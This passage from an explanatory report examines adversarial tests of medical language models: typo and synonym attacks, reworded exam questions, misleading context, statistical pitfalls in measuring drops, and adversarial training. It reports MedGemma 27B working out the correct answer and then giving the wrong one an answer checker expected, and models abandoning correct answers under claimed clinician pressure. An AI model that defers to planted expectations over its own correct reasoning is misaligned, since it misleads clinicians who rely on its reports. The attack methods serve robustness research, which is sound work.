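| Removed by people: annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6 |
| Kept | 7.2 |

About four in five examples never reached the annotators. More than half of all examples were removed because they did not fool every surrogate model, which is unrelated to whether their labels were correct. Annotators reviewed the remaining 19.5% and rejected 63% of those, or 12.3% of the total.

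Even the 63% figure needs a comparison, because people also disagree about unaltered items. Individual annotators were 80% to 89% accurate on those, depending on the task. If their errors were independent, between 9% and 25% of unaltered items would fail the same test of four matching votes out of five. The altered examples the annotators saw had also all fooled three models, and an edit that changes the correct answer is especially likely to fool models. The share of faulty items among all generated examples is therefore unknown, but it was clearly high among those that fooled the models.

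A drop in score caused by misspellings is usually better evidence of a weakness than an equal drop caused by automatic synonyms. Annotators rejected an average of 69% of the examples they saw from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, but only 36% of those from TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues used to make typos.

### Synonyms in medicine

Approximate synonyms are more likely to change the meaning of medical text than of film reviews. In the MedNLI example from Moradi and Samwald, the attack changed "acute STEMI" to "severe STEMI". A STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) is acute by definition, so replacing the nearly redundant "acute" with "severe" adds a new claim.

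The same attack changed "ST elevation" in the premise to "ST increase". A cardiologist would probably understand this, but the edit removes the standard term that connects the premise to the diagnosis.

Automatic checks are poorly suited to catching such errors. "Acute" and "severe" are both adjectives and appear in similar medical sentences, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Crowd workers might miss the problem too, since "acute pain" and "severe pain" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Even a typo can be unsafe in medicine, because one letter separates the ileum, part of the small intestine, from the ilium, part of the hip bone.

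Moradi and Samwald describe automatic limits on their attacks but no review by clinicians, and they present the STEMI item as unchanged in meaning. They did not measure how many of their altered items were faulty. If 63% of their successful attacks were faulty, as in AdvGLUE, only about 7 of the 18.9 points their models lost to replaced words would reflect a real weakness.

However, faulty items cannot explain every drop, because scores also fall on sets that clinicians have checked, such as the 68 questions from Bedi and colleagues and the brand-name swaps in RABBITS. In MedMisBench, which tests models with tailored false claims, reviewers did not confirm the original answer for 15.7% of sampled items. If the sample was representative, such items could account for at most 15.7 of the 33.1 points that the models lost on average.

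### Harder tasks

An altered question can require more of a model than the original did, even if its answer key is correct. Two of the seven forms of each question in ReMedQA change what the model has to do, although Cocchieri and colleagues call the seven "semantically equivalent".

Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so a model can answer by comparing the options, without deciding whether the best one is a good answer in its own right. When "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer, the model also has to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough to accept. Doctors need this skill, so failures on these questions matter, but they do not show that the model's original answer was a lucky guess or a memorised pattern. Testing doctors on the same altered questions would show how much of the drop comes from the harder task.

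Differences in the prompts may also have affected the results. Cocchieri and colleagues told models without built-in reasoning to choose "None of the provided options" if no other option was correct. Reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini received only the usual instruction to return the letter of the correct option. GPT-5-mini's drop from 94.4% to 72.4% on MedQA may be partly due to the lack of that instruction.

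Asking for the three incorrect options is closer to the original task, because a model that knows the right answer only has to list the others. Random guessing would give 25% in both forms. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 93.9% on this version, close to its standard score. Llama-3-8B fell from 61.4% to 28.9%, barely better than guessing, even though it answered 72.2% of the questions correctly with no options. It evidently had much of the medical knowledge, so the lower score shows a real weakness in following the reversed instruction.

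Replacing the answer labels A to D with Roman numerals does not change the task, so a drop in score is stronger evidence of a real weakness. On MedMCQA, GPT-5-mini fell from 82.5% to 67.8%, and OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, lost 7 and 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point, and Llama-3.3-70B gained 1.5. The OpenAI models may share a weakness, or the scoring software may have misread their answers, for example if they sometimes returned a letter instead of a numeral. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would help show which explanation is right.

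### Drop in points and relative drop

Keyboard typos lowered BioBERT's F1 for disease names in BC5CDR by 45.6 points, a relative drop of 52.8%. F1 combines missed names with wrongly marked ones, and different mixtures of these errors can produce the same score, so the relative drop does not mean that BioBERT missed 52.8% of the names it had previously found.

When models start from different scores, the choice of measure can decide which one looks more fragile. The table compares two models from ReMedQA on MedMCQA questions, before and after "None of the provided options" replaced the correct answer:

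| Measure | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 82.5% | 60.7% |
| Altered accuracy | 45.0% | 30.7% |
| Drop in points | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Relative drop | 45% | 49% |
| Relative drop in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing | 65% | 84% |
| Increase in error rate | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |

GPT-5-mini looks worse by the drop in points and by the increase in errors, while Llama-3-8B looks worse by both relative measures. The best measure depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many more mistakes to expect needs the drop in points. A researcher who wants to know how much of its ability a model keeps after the change might prefer a relative measure, ideally one that accounts for guessing. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a study reports both raw scores.

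### Why all-variants accuracy is so low

All-variants accuracy counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly, so it falls as researchers add versions. Suppose a model is 88% accurate on each of seven versions and its errors are independent. Its all-variants accuracy would be:

0.88⁷ = 0.409, or about 41%

Asking this model the same question seven times without rewording it would give the same low score. The score shows that the model makes mistakes unpredictably, which matters to anyone who relies on it, but does not show that rewording causes the mistakes.

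Real errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard in every form. If a model scores 88% on each of seven versions, its all-variants accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to 88%. It would be 88% if the model failed on the same questions in every version, and 16% (100% − 7 × 12%) if it never failed on the same question twice.

ReMedQA tested GPT-5-mini on seven forms of MedQA questions. If the model's errors on each form were independent, multiplying its seven accuracies would predict that it answered 46% of questions correctly in all seven forms. The actual figure was 65.9%, much closer to the maximum possible of 72.4%, so its errors on different forms often fell on the same questions.

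The best comparison would be a set of repeated, unaltered questions. If a model's accuracy across seven identical copies were also about 66%, the alterations would have had no effect of their own. ReMedQA does not include this comparison.

### Questions chosen because the model got them right

Many studies alter only questions that the model first answered correctly. This makes sense for finding answers that can be overturned, but it sets the starting score at 100%, so the score can only fall.

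Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly every time it is asked. It gets about 80 right, and researchers keep only those. If they ask the same 80 again without changing a word, the model will get about 64 right, which looks like a drop from 100% to 80%. On the full set of 100, it would still score about 80%, because it would also get about 16 of the other 20 questions right the second time.

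Pan and colleagues selected their questions in this way, and each of up to five rounds gave the model another chance to fail. A model that failed on 5% of unaltered repeats would fail at least once on 23% of the questions in five rounds (1 − 0.95⁵). Such failures are too few to explain the average failure rate of 94%, but they mean that the alterations had a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

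Pan and colleagues selected questions that the models had answered correctly when told that only one option was right, but in all the later tests they told the models that more than one could be right. That change alone reduced the scores of MedGemma, Gemma-3 and Llama-4-Scout by more than 35%, so these models would have failed many of the selected questions even without the rest of the attack. Four of the strongest models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, still scored above 90% with the new instruction, so their later failures are better evidence that the attack worked.

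Researchers can correct for this selection by asking the chosen questions again in their original form or by altering the full set and counting changes in both directions. The second method revealed the offsetting changes in MedMisBench when models saw true and false claims together.

AdvGLUE's items were selected because they fooled particular surrogate models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could do well simply by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, even though only RoBERTa was a surrogate. DeBERTa, which was not a surrogate either, got about 35% of the checked TextFooler items wrong. The set therefore reveals weaknesses that several models share, although it cannot show how common those weaknesses are.

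### Small samples

With 68 questions, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues, each answer is worth 1.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.8% on the altered versions, or 57 out of 68. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.838 × 0.162/68) = 0.088

The margin is therefore about 9 points either way. On all 1,273 questions in MedQA, it would be about 2 points.

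The uncertainty in a drop also depends on how many answers changed in each direction. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57. If six answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, the same kind of approximation gives an interval of 2 to 16 points for the drop. If eight changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the interval runs from just below zero to about 18 points, so the drop might be due to chance.

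Llama-3.3-70B's net loss of 26 questions is far too large to be explained by chance. Small samples can reveal large weaknesses, but they are unreliable for ranking models. The drops for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 8.8 and 16.2 points, differ by only five questions.

### Worst-case and realistic tests

Researchers also disagree about which alterations a robust model should withstand. Wang and colleagues designed AdvGLUE to approximate the worst case. Pan and colleagues argue that developers can train models to do well on any fixed set of questions, so a test should adapt to the model. They add that real patients revise their questions, leave things out and mention irrelevant or emotional details.

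Critics reply that an attack with many attempts is unlike ordinary use. Dirkson could make BioBERT fail on almost every name by trying up to 50 replacements, but a doctor writing a note uses one name, without searching for the one most likely to cause an error. The most effective change in Pan and colleagues' test turned a question about the most likely cause into one about the least likely, which a patient usually wouldn't do.

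Morris and colleagues suggest that the rules should depend on who might alter the text and why. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper has to keep it grammatical, but someone sharing an illegal copy of a document may not need to hide the edits, because readers already know about them. By the same reasoning, a worst-case test suits software that checks insurance claims, since a dishonest claimant could try many wordings. For a model that reads nurses' notes, it is more useful to measure how often ordinary errors cause harm. If 2% of notes contained a misspelled drug name and the model missed 30% of those names, typos would cause a missed drug in 0.6% of notes.

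Realistic tests can miss rare failures. If a model makes no errors on 300 typical items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Across a million messages, that would be 10,000 errors. An adversarial search can find such failures more efficiently. Researchers can then have experts check them and estimate how often similar text occurs in practice.

### What a sound report should state

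The success rate of an attack is not enough by itself. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls it "fundamentally flawed" as a measure because it hides whether the altered text kept its meaning. Readers can judge a drop much better if a study reports:

- **The items:** each original with its altered version, as Bai and colleagues recommend, and how the researchers selected them.
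- **The checking:** who reviewed the altered items, what they were asked and how many they rejected. Medical items need reviewers with clinical training.
- **Human performance:** how well suitable people do on both versions, especially when the alteration changes the task.
- **The scores:** original and altered scores under the same prompt and settings, with the number of questions, a confidence interval and the number of answers that changed in each direction.
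- **Ordinary variation:** how often answers change when the model receives the same unaltered question again.
- **The search:** which edits were allowed, what information the attack took from the model and how many attempts it had.

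## What makes a specialised model more robust

Training a model on a large amount of medical text should expose it to more drug names and abbreviations, which might also make it harder to mislead. The best way to check is to test the specialised model and the general model it was built from on the same altered items. Many comparisons instead use a general model with a different size, design and starting score, and these differences can outweigh any effect of the medical training.

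### Biomedical text and BERT-type models

In 2021, Araujo and colleagues ran their typo and synonym tests on both general and biomedical models. The table gives the average relative drop in F1 across four test sets and three kinds of alteration. The figures for BioELMo and the biomedical word list are derived from the published scores.

| How the model reads words | Specialised model | Relative drop (%) | General model | Relative drop (%) |
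|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | BioBERT | 34.4 | BERT | 39.6 |
| Word pieces | BlueBERT | 37.9 | BERT | 39.6 |
| Characters | BioELMo | 26.4 | ELMo | 34.4 |
| Whole words | Biomedical word list | 59.8 | General word list | 59.6 |

BlueBERT is a BERT model trained on 4 billion words of PubMed abstracts. Araujo and colleagues suggest that BioBERT did better because its training text was larger and more varied.

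Training on biomedical text made models that process word pieces or characters more robust, but made no difference to systems that look up whole words. How a model processes words mattered at least as much as its training text, since the general version of ELMo lost the same share of its score as BioBERT.

BioBERT's advantage over BERT is almost entirely in handling typos, which caused an average relative performance drop of 36.0% for BioBERT and 43.7% for BERT. Synonyms affected the two models almost equally, with drops of 31.2% and 31.5%. This is surprising, because training on biomedical text ought to teach a model that "heart conduction disorder" and "arrhythmia" are both diseases.

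BioBERT's advantage also nearly disappears when the drop is measured in points instead of as a share of the original score. BioBERT lost 31 points from an average of about 90 on the original test sets, and BERT lost 32 from about 82. Much of the difference between their relative drops therefore comes from BioBERT's higher starting score.

The kind of specialised text a model trains on may also affect its robustness. In the attacks by Moradi and Samwald, Bio-ClinicalBERT, which had trained on hospital notes, was the most robust model on the two clinical tasks. With altered letters, it lost 17.0 points on MedNLI, compared with 19.6 for BioBERT. On PubMedQA, which uses research abstracts, it lost 21.8 points, compared with 18.9 for BioBERT.

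Part of the MedNLI result could come from the overlap between that test set and Bio-ClinicalBERT's training notes. Bio-ClinicalBERT beat BioBERT by only 0.6 points on the other clinical task, which uses sentences from the Mayo Clinic. Moradi and Samwald tested no general model, so their study cannot show whether biomedical training improves robustness.

In 2020, Araujo and colleagues compared two biomedical models, one trained only on PubMed and the other on PubMed and hospital notes. They judged the PubMed-only model more robust in most cases. Their tests used text from research papers, so the hospital notes were a poor match. In named entity recognition, however, the differences were mostly small and did not always favour the same model.

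### Medical models and their general counterparts

Cocchieri and colleagues tested three generative medical models alongside the general models they were built on. The table shows averages across their three sets of exam questions, in percent. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all seven forms, and ReCon is the share it answered the same way in all seven.

| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
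|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1 | 8.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 58.0 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| MediPhi-3.8B (medical) | 54.9 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that specialisation offers no gain in robustness. This holds for MediPhi, which did worse than its base model on all three measures, but not for Llama3-Med42-8B, which did better than its base model on all three.

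MedGemma 4B was more accurate than Gemma on average, but its ReAcc was about half as high. Much of this gap probably arose because MedGemma almost never chose "None of the provided options".

A larger set of matched models gave similarly mixed results. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them medical. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or putting clinical terms into everyday language.

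The rewordings were checked with unusual care for changes in meaning. Three natural language inference models judged whether each rewording and its original question entailed each other, and a rewording passed if at least two models found that they did. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the 1,776 rewordings that passed, leaving 1,761.

For each question, Alkaeed and colleagues calculated the share of rewordings that changed a model's answer. They used the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so an unaltered question would always get the same answer. Random variation between runs therefore cannot explain the changes, though it might in ReMedQA.

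Some medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were competitive, and medical training had no consistent effect on stability. All the models were small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

Medical training had equally uneven effects on accuracy before any rewording. On 100 MedQA questions, a biomedical version of Qwen 3 scored 72% and the general version 56%. MediChat-Llama 3 scored 44%, while the general Llama 3.1 8B scored 66%. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged abilities the model already had, although the two models come from different versions of Llama.

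One pair of models adds no information. The 3-billion-parameter MedQwen 2.5 and its general counterpart have identical accuracy and confidence scores on both sets of questions, so the researchers may have tested the same model twice or copied a row of results.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a broader comparison on unaltered questions. After allowing for chance and the effect of the prompt, only two of seven medical language models did better than their base models more often than they did worse. With three sample questions in the prompt, medical models were better in 12.4% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest. Training that adds so little measurable knowledge is unlikely to make a model much more robust.

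Matched comparisons on other tests also give little evidence that specialisation makes models more robust. Two medical versions of Llama-3-8B lost about twice as many points as the original when brand names replaced generic drug names. On edited clinical trial statements, a fine-tuned Meditron mostly learned to answer "contradiction", while a general Llama-2 chat model of the same size did not.

Whether specialised models look more robust can depend on how the questions are altered. In *CLINIC*, medical models did well when researchers changed questions in subtle, misleading ways, but were less reliable when the context introduced a risk factor that the question then ruled out. Both scores measure how similar a model's two responses are, not whether they are right.

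*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes the medical model BioLlama3 as the most robust of five models on 100 questions, but this claim is weaker than it looks. The study scored answers by their similarity to a reference text, which does not show whether the medical answer was right. When the questions' sentence structure was changed, BioLlama3's score fell by 5.4 points on one similarity measure and 8.0 on another, while the general model Llama 3 lost only 4.3 and 2.8.

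### Model size and starting score

MedQA-Followup, which tests whether a model keeps a correct answer, compares specialised and general models that differ in size and original accuracy. The table gives the original accuracy and the relative drops Manczak and colleagues found, all in percent.

| Test | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
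| Original accuracy | 64.2 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Wrong suggestion in the first prompt | 17.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| More plausible wrong options | 12.6 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Misleading reference text after the answer | 62.1 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 85.2 | 48.3 |
| Unusual cases described after the answer | 4.9 | 1.3 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 21.7 |
| Average over four kinds of added context | 37.6 | 32.8 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 33.2 |

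MedGemma 27B lost 6.9% of its accuracy when the first prompt contained a wrong suggestion, while GPT-4.1 lost only 0.4%. These drops closely track the models' starting scores, so they may not be evidence against specialised models. A model that is less sure of an answer is probably easier to mislead, whatever text it was trained on. When the wrong options were replaced with more plausible ones, all five models lost about the same share of their accuracy.

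MedGemma 27B and GPT-4.1 were also level on average when Manczak and colleagues added context after the first answer, but they were vulnerable to different kinds of context. Descriptions of unusual cases hardly affected MedGemma 27B but cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than a fifth. Text written to support a specific wrong answer did more damage to MedGemma 27B. The researchers did not test the general Gemma 3 models, so they cannot show whether medical training caused either pattern.

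The larger MedGemma usually did better than the smaller one, with some exceptions. Telling the models that a senior clinician favoured a wrong answer lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy by 48.7% and MedGemma 27B's by 11.0%. Telling them that an answer checker expected the wrong answer lowered the 4B model's accuracy by only 9.7% but the 27B model's by 52.6%. In one case, MedGemma 27B calculated the correct death rate and then gave the checker's answer anyway.

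Model size seems to matter a great deal in ReMedQA. The six models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had a ReAcc of 3% to 15%, while the five larger models had 36% to 58%. Llama-3-8B scored 8.9% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 35.8%.

However, ReAcc rises steeply with ordinary accuracy. The two Llama models have average accuracies of roughly 55% and 75%. If their errors were independent across the seven forms, their ReAcc would be about 1.5% (0.55⁷) and 13% (0.75⁷). Much of the gap between them would therefore exist even if the larger model were no more consistent across forms than expected for its accuracy.

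GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B allow a fairer comparison because their average accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%. GPT-OSS-20B had the higher ReAcc, 43.4% against 35.8%, despite having less than a third as many parameters. It reasons at length before it answers, which may have helped, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Medical images

Specialised models did better in one test with images. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered scans and photographs instead of text, adding general faults, such as blur and noise, and faults typical of one kind of image, such as the streaks that metal causes in a CT scan.

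When models answered questions about the images, the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash started with the highest accuracy, 67.0%, and lost 36.1 points, or 54% of its starting accuracy. Every medical model lost less than 8 points, and MedGemma lost only 3.1. But GPT-4o-mini, also a general model, started at 50.0% and lost only 12% of that, so the large drop reflects a problem with Gemini rather than with general models as a group.

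Gemini's average loss of 36 points may also need checking. Cui and colleagues write that even the most damaging faults, two kinds of blur, lower scores on these questions by around 8 points. If that is an average over all five models, it is too low to fit with Gemini's loss.

The way developers fine-tune a model may also matter. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma to draw a box around part of an image, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Its accuracy on this task fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on altered ones. The general models had no such fine-tuning and scored at most 10% even on clean images, so their accuracy could fall by at most 10 percentage points.

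Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but reduces robustness. Alternatively, poor images may simply affect drawing a precise box more than answering a question.

Their tests of two models that outline organs and tumours are better evidence, because they compare several kinds of fine-tuning on the same task. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the correct outline fell by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after training all the parameters. Most of that difference came from one of the two models. Neither is a language model, so the result is only weak evidence of what might happen with text.

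### How adversarial training works

Developers can also train a model directly on altered examples, which is known as adversarial training. The strictest version uses the same set of allowed alterations as worst-case accuracy. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and J for its loss, the same measure of error that HotFlip uses. Training then aims for:

min over θ of (1/n) × Σᵢ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of J(θ, x′, yᵢ)

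For each training text xᵢ, the inner step searches the allowed versions S(xᵢ) for the one with the highest loss. The outer step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on that version. The two steps alternate, so the search always targets the current model.

Suppose a sentence has three allowed versions containing "penicillin", "penicilin" and "pencillin", with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2. The model trains on "pencillin" because its loss is the highest. If training reduces that loss to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the next round uses "penicilin".

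An exact search is rarely possible with text, and an approximate one must still query the model many times during training. A simpler method is to make one altered copy x̃ᵢ of each training example in advance and train on both:

min over θ of (1/2n) × Σᵢ [J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + J(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)]

Araujo and colleagues, and Moradi and Samwald, trained models on some mix of original and altered examples. This takes much less computation than updating the altered examples as the model improves, but training may never include the alterations that would be hardest for the finished model.

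### Results of adversarial training

Araujo and colleagues trained separate copies of BioBERT with each kind of alteration. These are the F1 scores for disease names in BC5CDR:

| Alteration used in training and testing | Altered set, before | Altered set, after | Original set, before | Original set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 40.7 | 75.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Swapped letters | 47.3 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
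| Synonyms | 36.6 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |

Training on keyboard typos recovered about three quarters of the 45.6 points that BioBERT had lost, without lowering its score on the original sentences. Training on synonyms recovered more but lowered that score by 2.3 points.

Systems that look up whole words gained less. The one using biomedical embeddings rose from 13.2 to 30.3 on disease names with keyboard typos. It can learn the misspellings in its training set, but it still treats a new one as an unknown word.

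In one case, BlueBERT on chemicals with swapped letters, F1 fell from 70.8 to 65.6 after adversarial training. This drop may be another result of the 2021 study's apparent mix-up between the two kinds of typo. From the 2020 study's starting score of 58.3, F1 would have risen by 7.3 points.

Adversarial training can worsen a model's performance on unaltered text when little training data is available. In 2020, Araujo and colleagues also tried it on BioSSES, a small set of sentence pairs that models rate for similarity. For the model trained only on PubMed, the correlation with human ratings of the original pairs fell from 0.829 to 0.790 after training with synonyms and to 0.566 after training with swapped letters. They write that the method had no significant impact on the original tasks, which is true for named entity recognition but not for BioSSES.

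Moradi and Samwald found gains on both altered and original text. They trained four biomedical models on items from their letter attacks, their word attacks or both, and then tested every model on both kinds. The average gains over five tasks, in points, were:

| Altered examples used in training | Gain on altered test items | Gain on original test items |
|---|---|---|
| Altered letters | 11.5 | 1.3 |
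| Replaced words | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 13.2 | 3.3 |

Their headline figures, 11.3 points on altered items and 2.4 on original ones, are averages of these three rows. Training on both kinds raised BioBERT's accuracy on altered MedNLI items from 66.4% to 79.3%, still below the 85.6% it had scored on the original items before adversarial training.

Moradi and Samwald attribute the gains on original items to the extra variety in the training data, which can stop a model from memorising its examples. The larger training set might also have helped because the models trained for longer. Training on unaltered copies of the original examples for the same number of steps would show how much the alterations contributed.

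### Training and testing on the same alterations

These gains show how well a model handles the kinds of alteration it was trained on, but a hospital also needs it to handle kinds that nobody anticipated.

The synonym results from Araujo and colleagues are especially vulnerable to this problem. A disease that appeared in both the training and test sets would probably get the same new name from UMLS in both. BioBERT could then learn that "heart conduction disorder" is a disease without getting better at recognising unfamiliar synonyms. Typos involve a random letter, so they are less likely to repeat exactly, and BioBERT recovered less of its score on them.

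Moradi and Samwald's results offer slight evidence that training on altered letters also helped with replaced words. Half of their attacks altered letters and half replaced words. If the training had fully closed the gap on misspelled items and done nothing for replaced words, the average gain would have been about 11.1 points. The actual gain was 11.5 points.

The same four attack programs produced both the training and test items. Moradi and Samwald do not report testing on an attack left out of training, or say whether they reran the attacks on the retrained models. If they instead reused items that had fooled the old models, part of the gain could arise because such items often fail to fool a different model, even one with no adversarial training.

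Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that the benefit can be narrow. They trained a reading system on paragraphs with a misleading sentence at the end, and its F1 on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the beginning and used different made-up answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, little better than the 34.3 of the system without this training.

Faulty altered items can do more harm in training than in testing. The MedNLI attack that changed "acute STEMI" to "severe STEMI" kept the label "entailment". A model trained on many such items learns to treat "acute" and "severe" as interchangeable, and may then miss a real difference between them. Adversarial training could therefore reduce oversensitivity but increase overstability.

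Neither group checked for this with edits that should change the answer. A better design would train on those edits as well as ones that should leave the answer unchanged, and keep some types of each only for the final test.

### Hiding the topic of a paper

Ming and colleagues tried to prevent their classifier from relying on misleading clues. It labels research papers by study design, but it depended too heavily on each paper's topic. They compared two remedies, separately and together.

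The simpler remedy is entity masking. In half of the training papers, software replaced the names of diseases, drugs, body parts and other topical terms with markers showing only their type, such as "disorder" or "chemical". The model could no longer use a particular disease as a clue and had to rely more on words like "randomized".

The other remedy is domain-adversarial training. Here "adversarial" refers to two parts of a network with opposing goals, and nobody alters the text. A second classifier tries to predict which of 53 topic terms, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases", apply to a paper. It works from the same internal representation as the study-design classifier. In the usual form of the method, the shared part of the network learns to minimise:

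loss on study design − λ × loss on topic

The minus sign rewards the shared part for making the topic harder to predict, while the topic classifier keeps trying to predict it. Ming and colleagues increased λ from 0 towards 0.5 during training:

λ(p) = 0.5 × (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

Here p is the fraction of the maximum training time that has passed. The value of λ is 0.23 after a tenth of that time and 0.49 at the halfway point. The gradual start lets the network learn something about study design before the pressure to hide the topic becomes strong.

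The table compares scores on the original papers and on the hardest altered version:

| Training | F1, original papers | F1, altered papers | Correct labels lost after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 57.3 | 25.4 |
| Entity masking | 66.8 | 60.1 | 20.6 |
| Domain-adversarial | 67.1 | 57.6 | 25.3 |
| Both | 67.1 | 60.4 | 19.9 |

Almost all of the gain in robustness came from masking. For randomised trials in humans, masking nearly halved the drop in F1, to 10.1 points. Domain-adversarial training left the overall drop unchanged at 9.5 points and slightly raised the score on original papers. The 53 topic terms used in this training are broad, so the network may have learned to hide them while still relying on the names of particular diseases and drugs.

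Masking every training paper reduced F1 to 66.1 on original papers and 59.1 on altered ones. It leaves the model with no ordinary text to train on, and may also remove some useful information.

These results have the same limit as those for typos and synonyms. The same software, looking for the same six groups of terms, found the terms to mask in training and the terms to replace in the test. The test therefore shows that the model became less dependent on those terms, but not how it would handle a topical clue that the software misses.

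### Methods for generative models

Researchers have published much less about training generative medical models to resist altered questions. *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) presents one method for models that answer questions about medical images. These models often gave inconsistent answers when a question was reworded without changing its meaning.

The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning on more varied questions, similar to mixing original and altered examples, which had worked for BERT-type models. This improved robustness only marginally. They then built a data set of questions about CT scans, MRI scans, X-rays and tissue samples, with changes to single words, whole sentences and meaning.

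Their method combines consistency learning with contrastive learning. In general, consistency learning penalises a model for responding differently to two versions of the same question, whereas ordinary fine-tuning rewards a right answer to each version separately. Contrastive learning teaches the model to represent matching examples similarly and non-matching ones differently.

A model could satisfy the consistency penalty by giving the same wrong answer every time, so training also needs to reward correct answers and include questions for which the answer should change.

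Manczak and colleagues propose adversarial training on whole conversations to keep models from abandoning correct answers under pressure. They also suggest training models to resist challenges more firmly when the model is confident, and flagging large changes of answer for a person to review. They did not test any of these ideas. A model that learned only to stand firm might also ignore a doctor who had found a real mistake, so the training conversations would need to include both correct and incorrect challenges.

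## Whether developers run these tests before release

Developers of specialised models seldom publish results on perturbed test sets when they release a model. Two surveys suggest this, as do the release papers of well-known models (the papers, technical reports or model cards in which developers first present them). This evidence covers only published results, and developers may also run tests that they never report.

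### Two surveys of scientific and biomedical models

Ho and colleagues reviewed 117 scientific language models from 2019 to September 2023, 85 of them biomedical and 13 chemical. They observed that few had undergone adversarial tests, and urged developers to run such tests while building a model. They did not count the tested models, so "few" is an informed impression from reading the papers.

By one count, the developers of 49 models claimed to have beaten earlier models or set a new record. In ordinary tests, 26 of these models were evaluated on only one kind of task, 8 on a single dataset and 14 on two. Testing on one or two datasets gives a team little evidence of how its model handles other ordinary text, let alone altered text.

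Developers also favoured simple tasks. They tested 58 models on named entity recognition, 31 on question answering and 20 on natural language inference. Of the 20 most popular datasets, 11 were for named entity recognition and only one, MedNLI, was for inference. Ho and colleagues called for larger inference datasets that include adversarial examples.

In September 2020, the model BioALBERT reached an average F1 of 94.7 on five test sets for named entity recognition, which no later model in Ho and colleagues' survey matched. But it scored only 84.0 on one of them, JNLPBA. Ho and colleagues suspected that the high scores on the others came from overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new text. They suggested adversarial sets as a further check.

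The JNLPBA score is weak evidence for this suspicion because that test set is hard for every model; the best BERT-type model in the survey scored 80.1. Replacing the disease names in NCBI-Disease with unfamiliar ones would be a better test, since a model that memorised names should lose more points than one that learned to use the surrounding words.

The second survey covers a wider range of models. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Xian had also led the 2024 study of misleading answer options. The team looked for any evidence of robustness that developers had presented:

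| Evidence of robustness | Share of models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3 |
| Data from external sites | 9.8 |
| Shifted data | 5.9 |
| Synthetic data | 3.9 |

These shares correspond to 16, 17, 5, 3 and 2 models out of 51. Some models had more than one kind of test, so the categories overlap. Shifted data differ systematically from the training data, and synthetic data are artificially generated. A perturbed test set could fall under either heading, so the table does not give the share of models that had adversarial tests.

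The sample also includes models that process medical images and other data, so none of these percentages describes language models alone. Even if the 51 models were a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 13 points either way. The survey is still good evidence that many developers present no robustness results.

### Why similar scores on several datasets prove little

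A third of the models in the survey relied on consistent performance across datasets. Xian and colleagues object that the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. If two datasets share a source and style, a model can use the same shortcut on both.

Keyboard typos roughly halve BioBERT's scores for recognizing disease names in BC5CDR and NCBI-Disease, two sets of PubMed abstracts. The model's original scores were similar on both sets and did not reveal this weakness.

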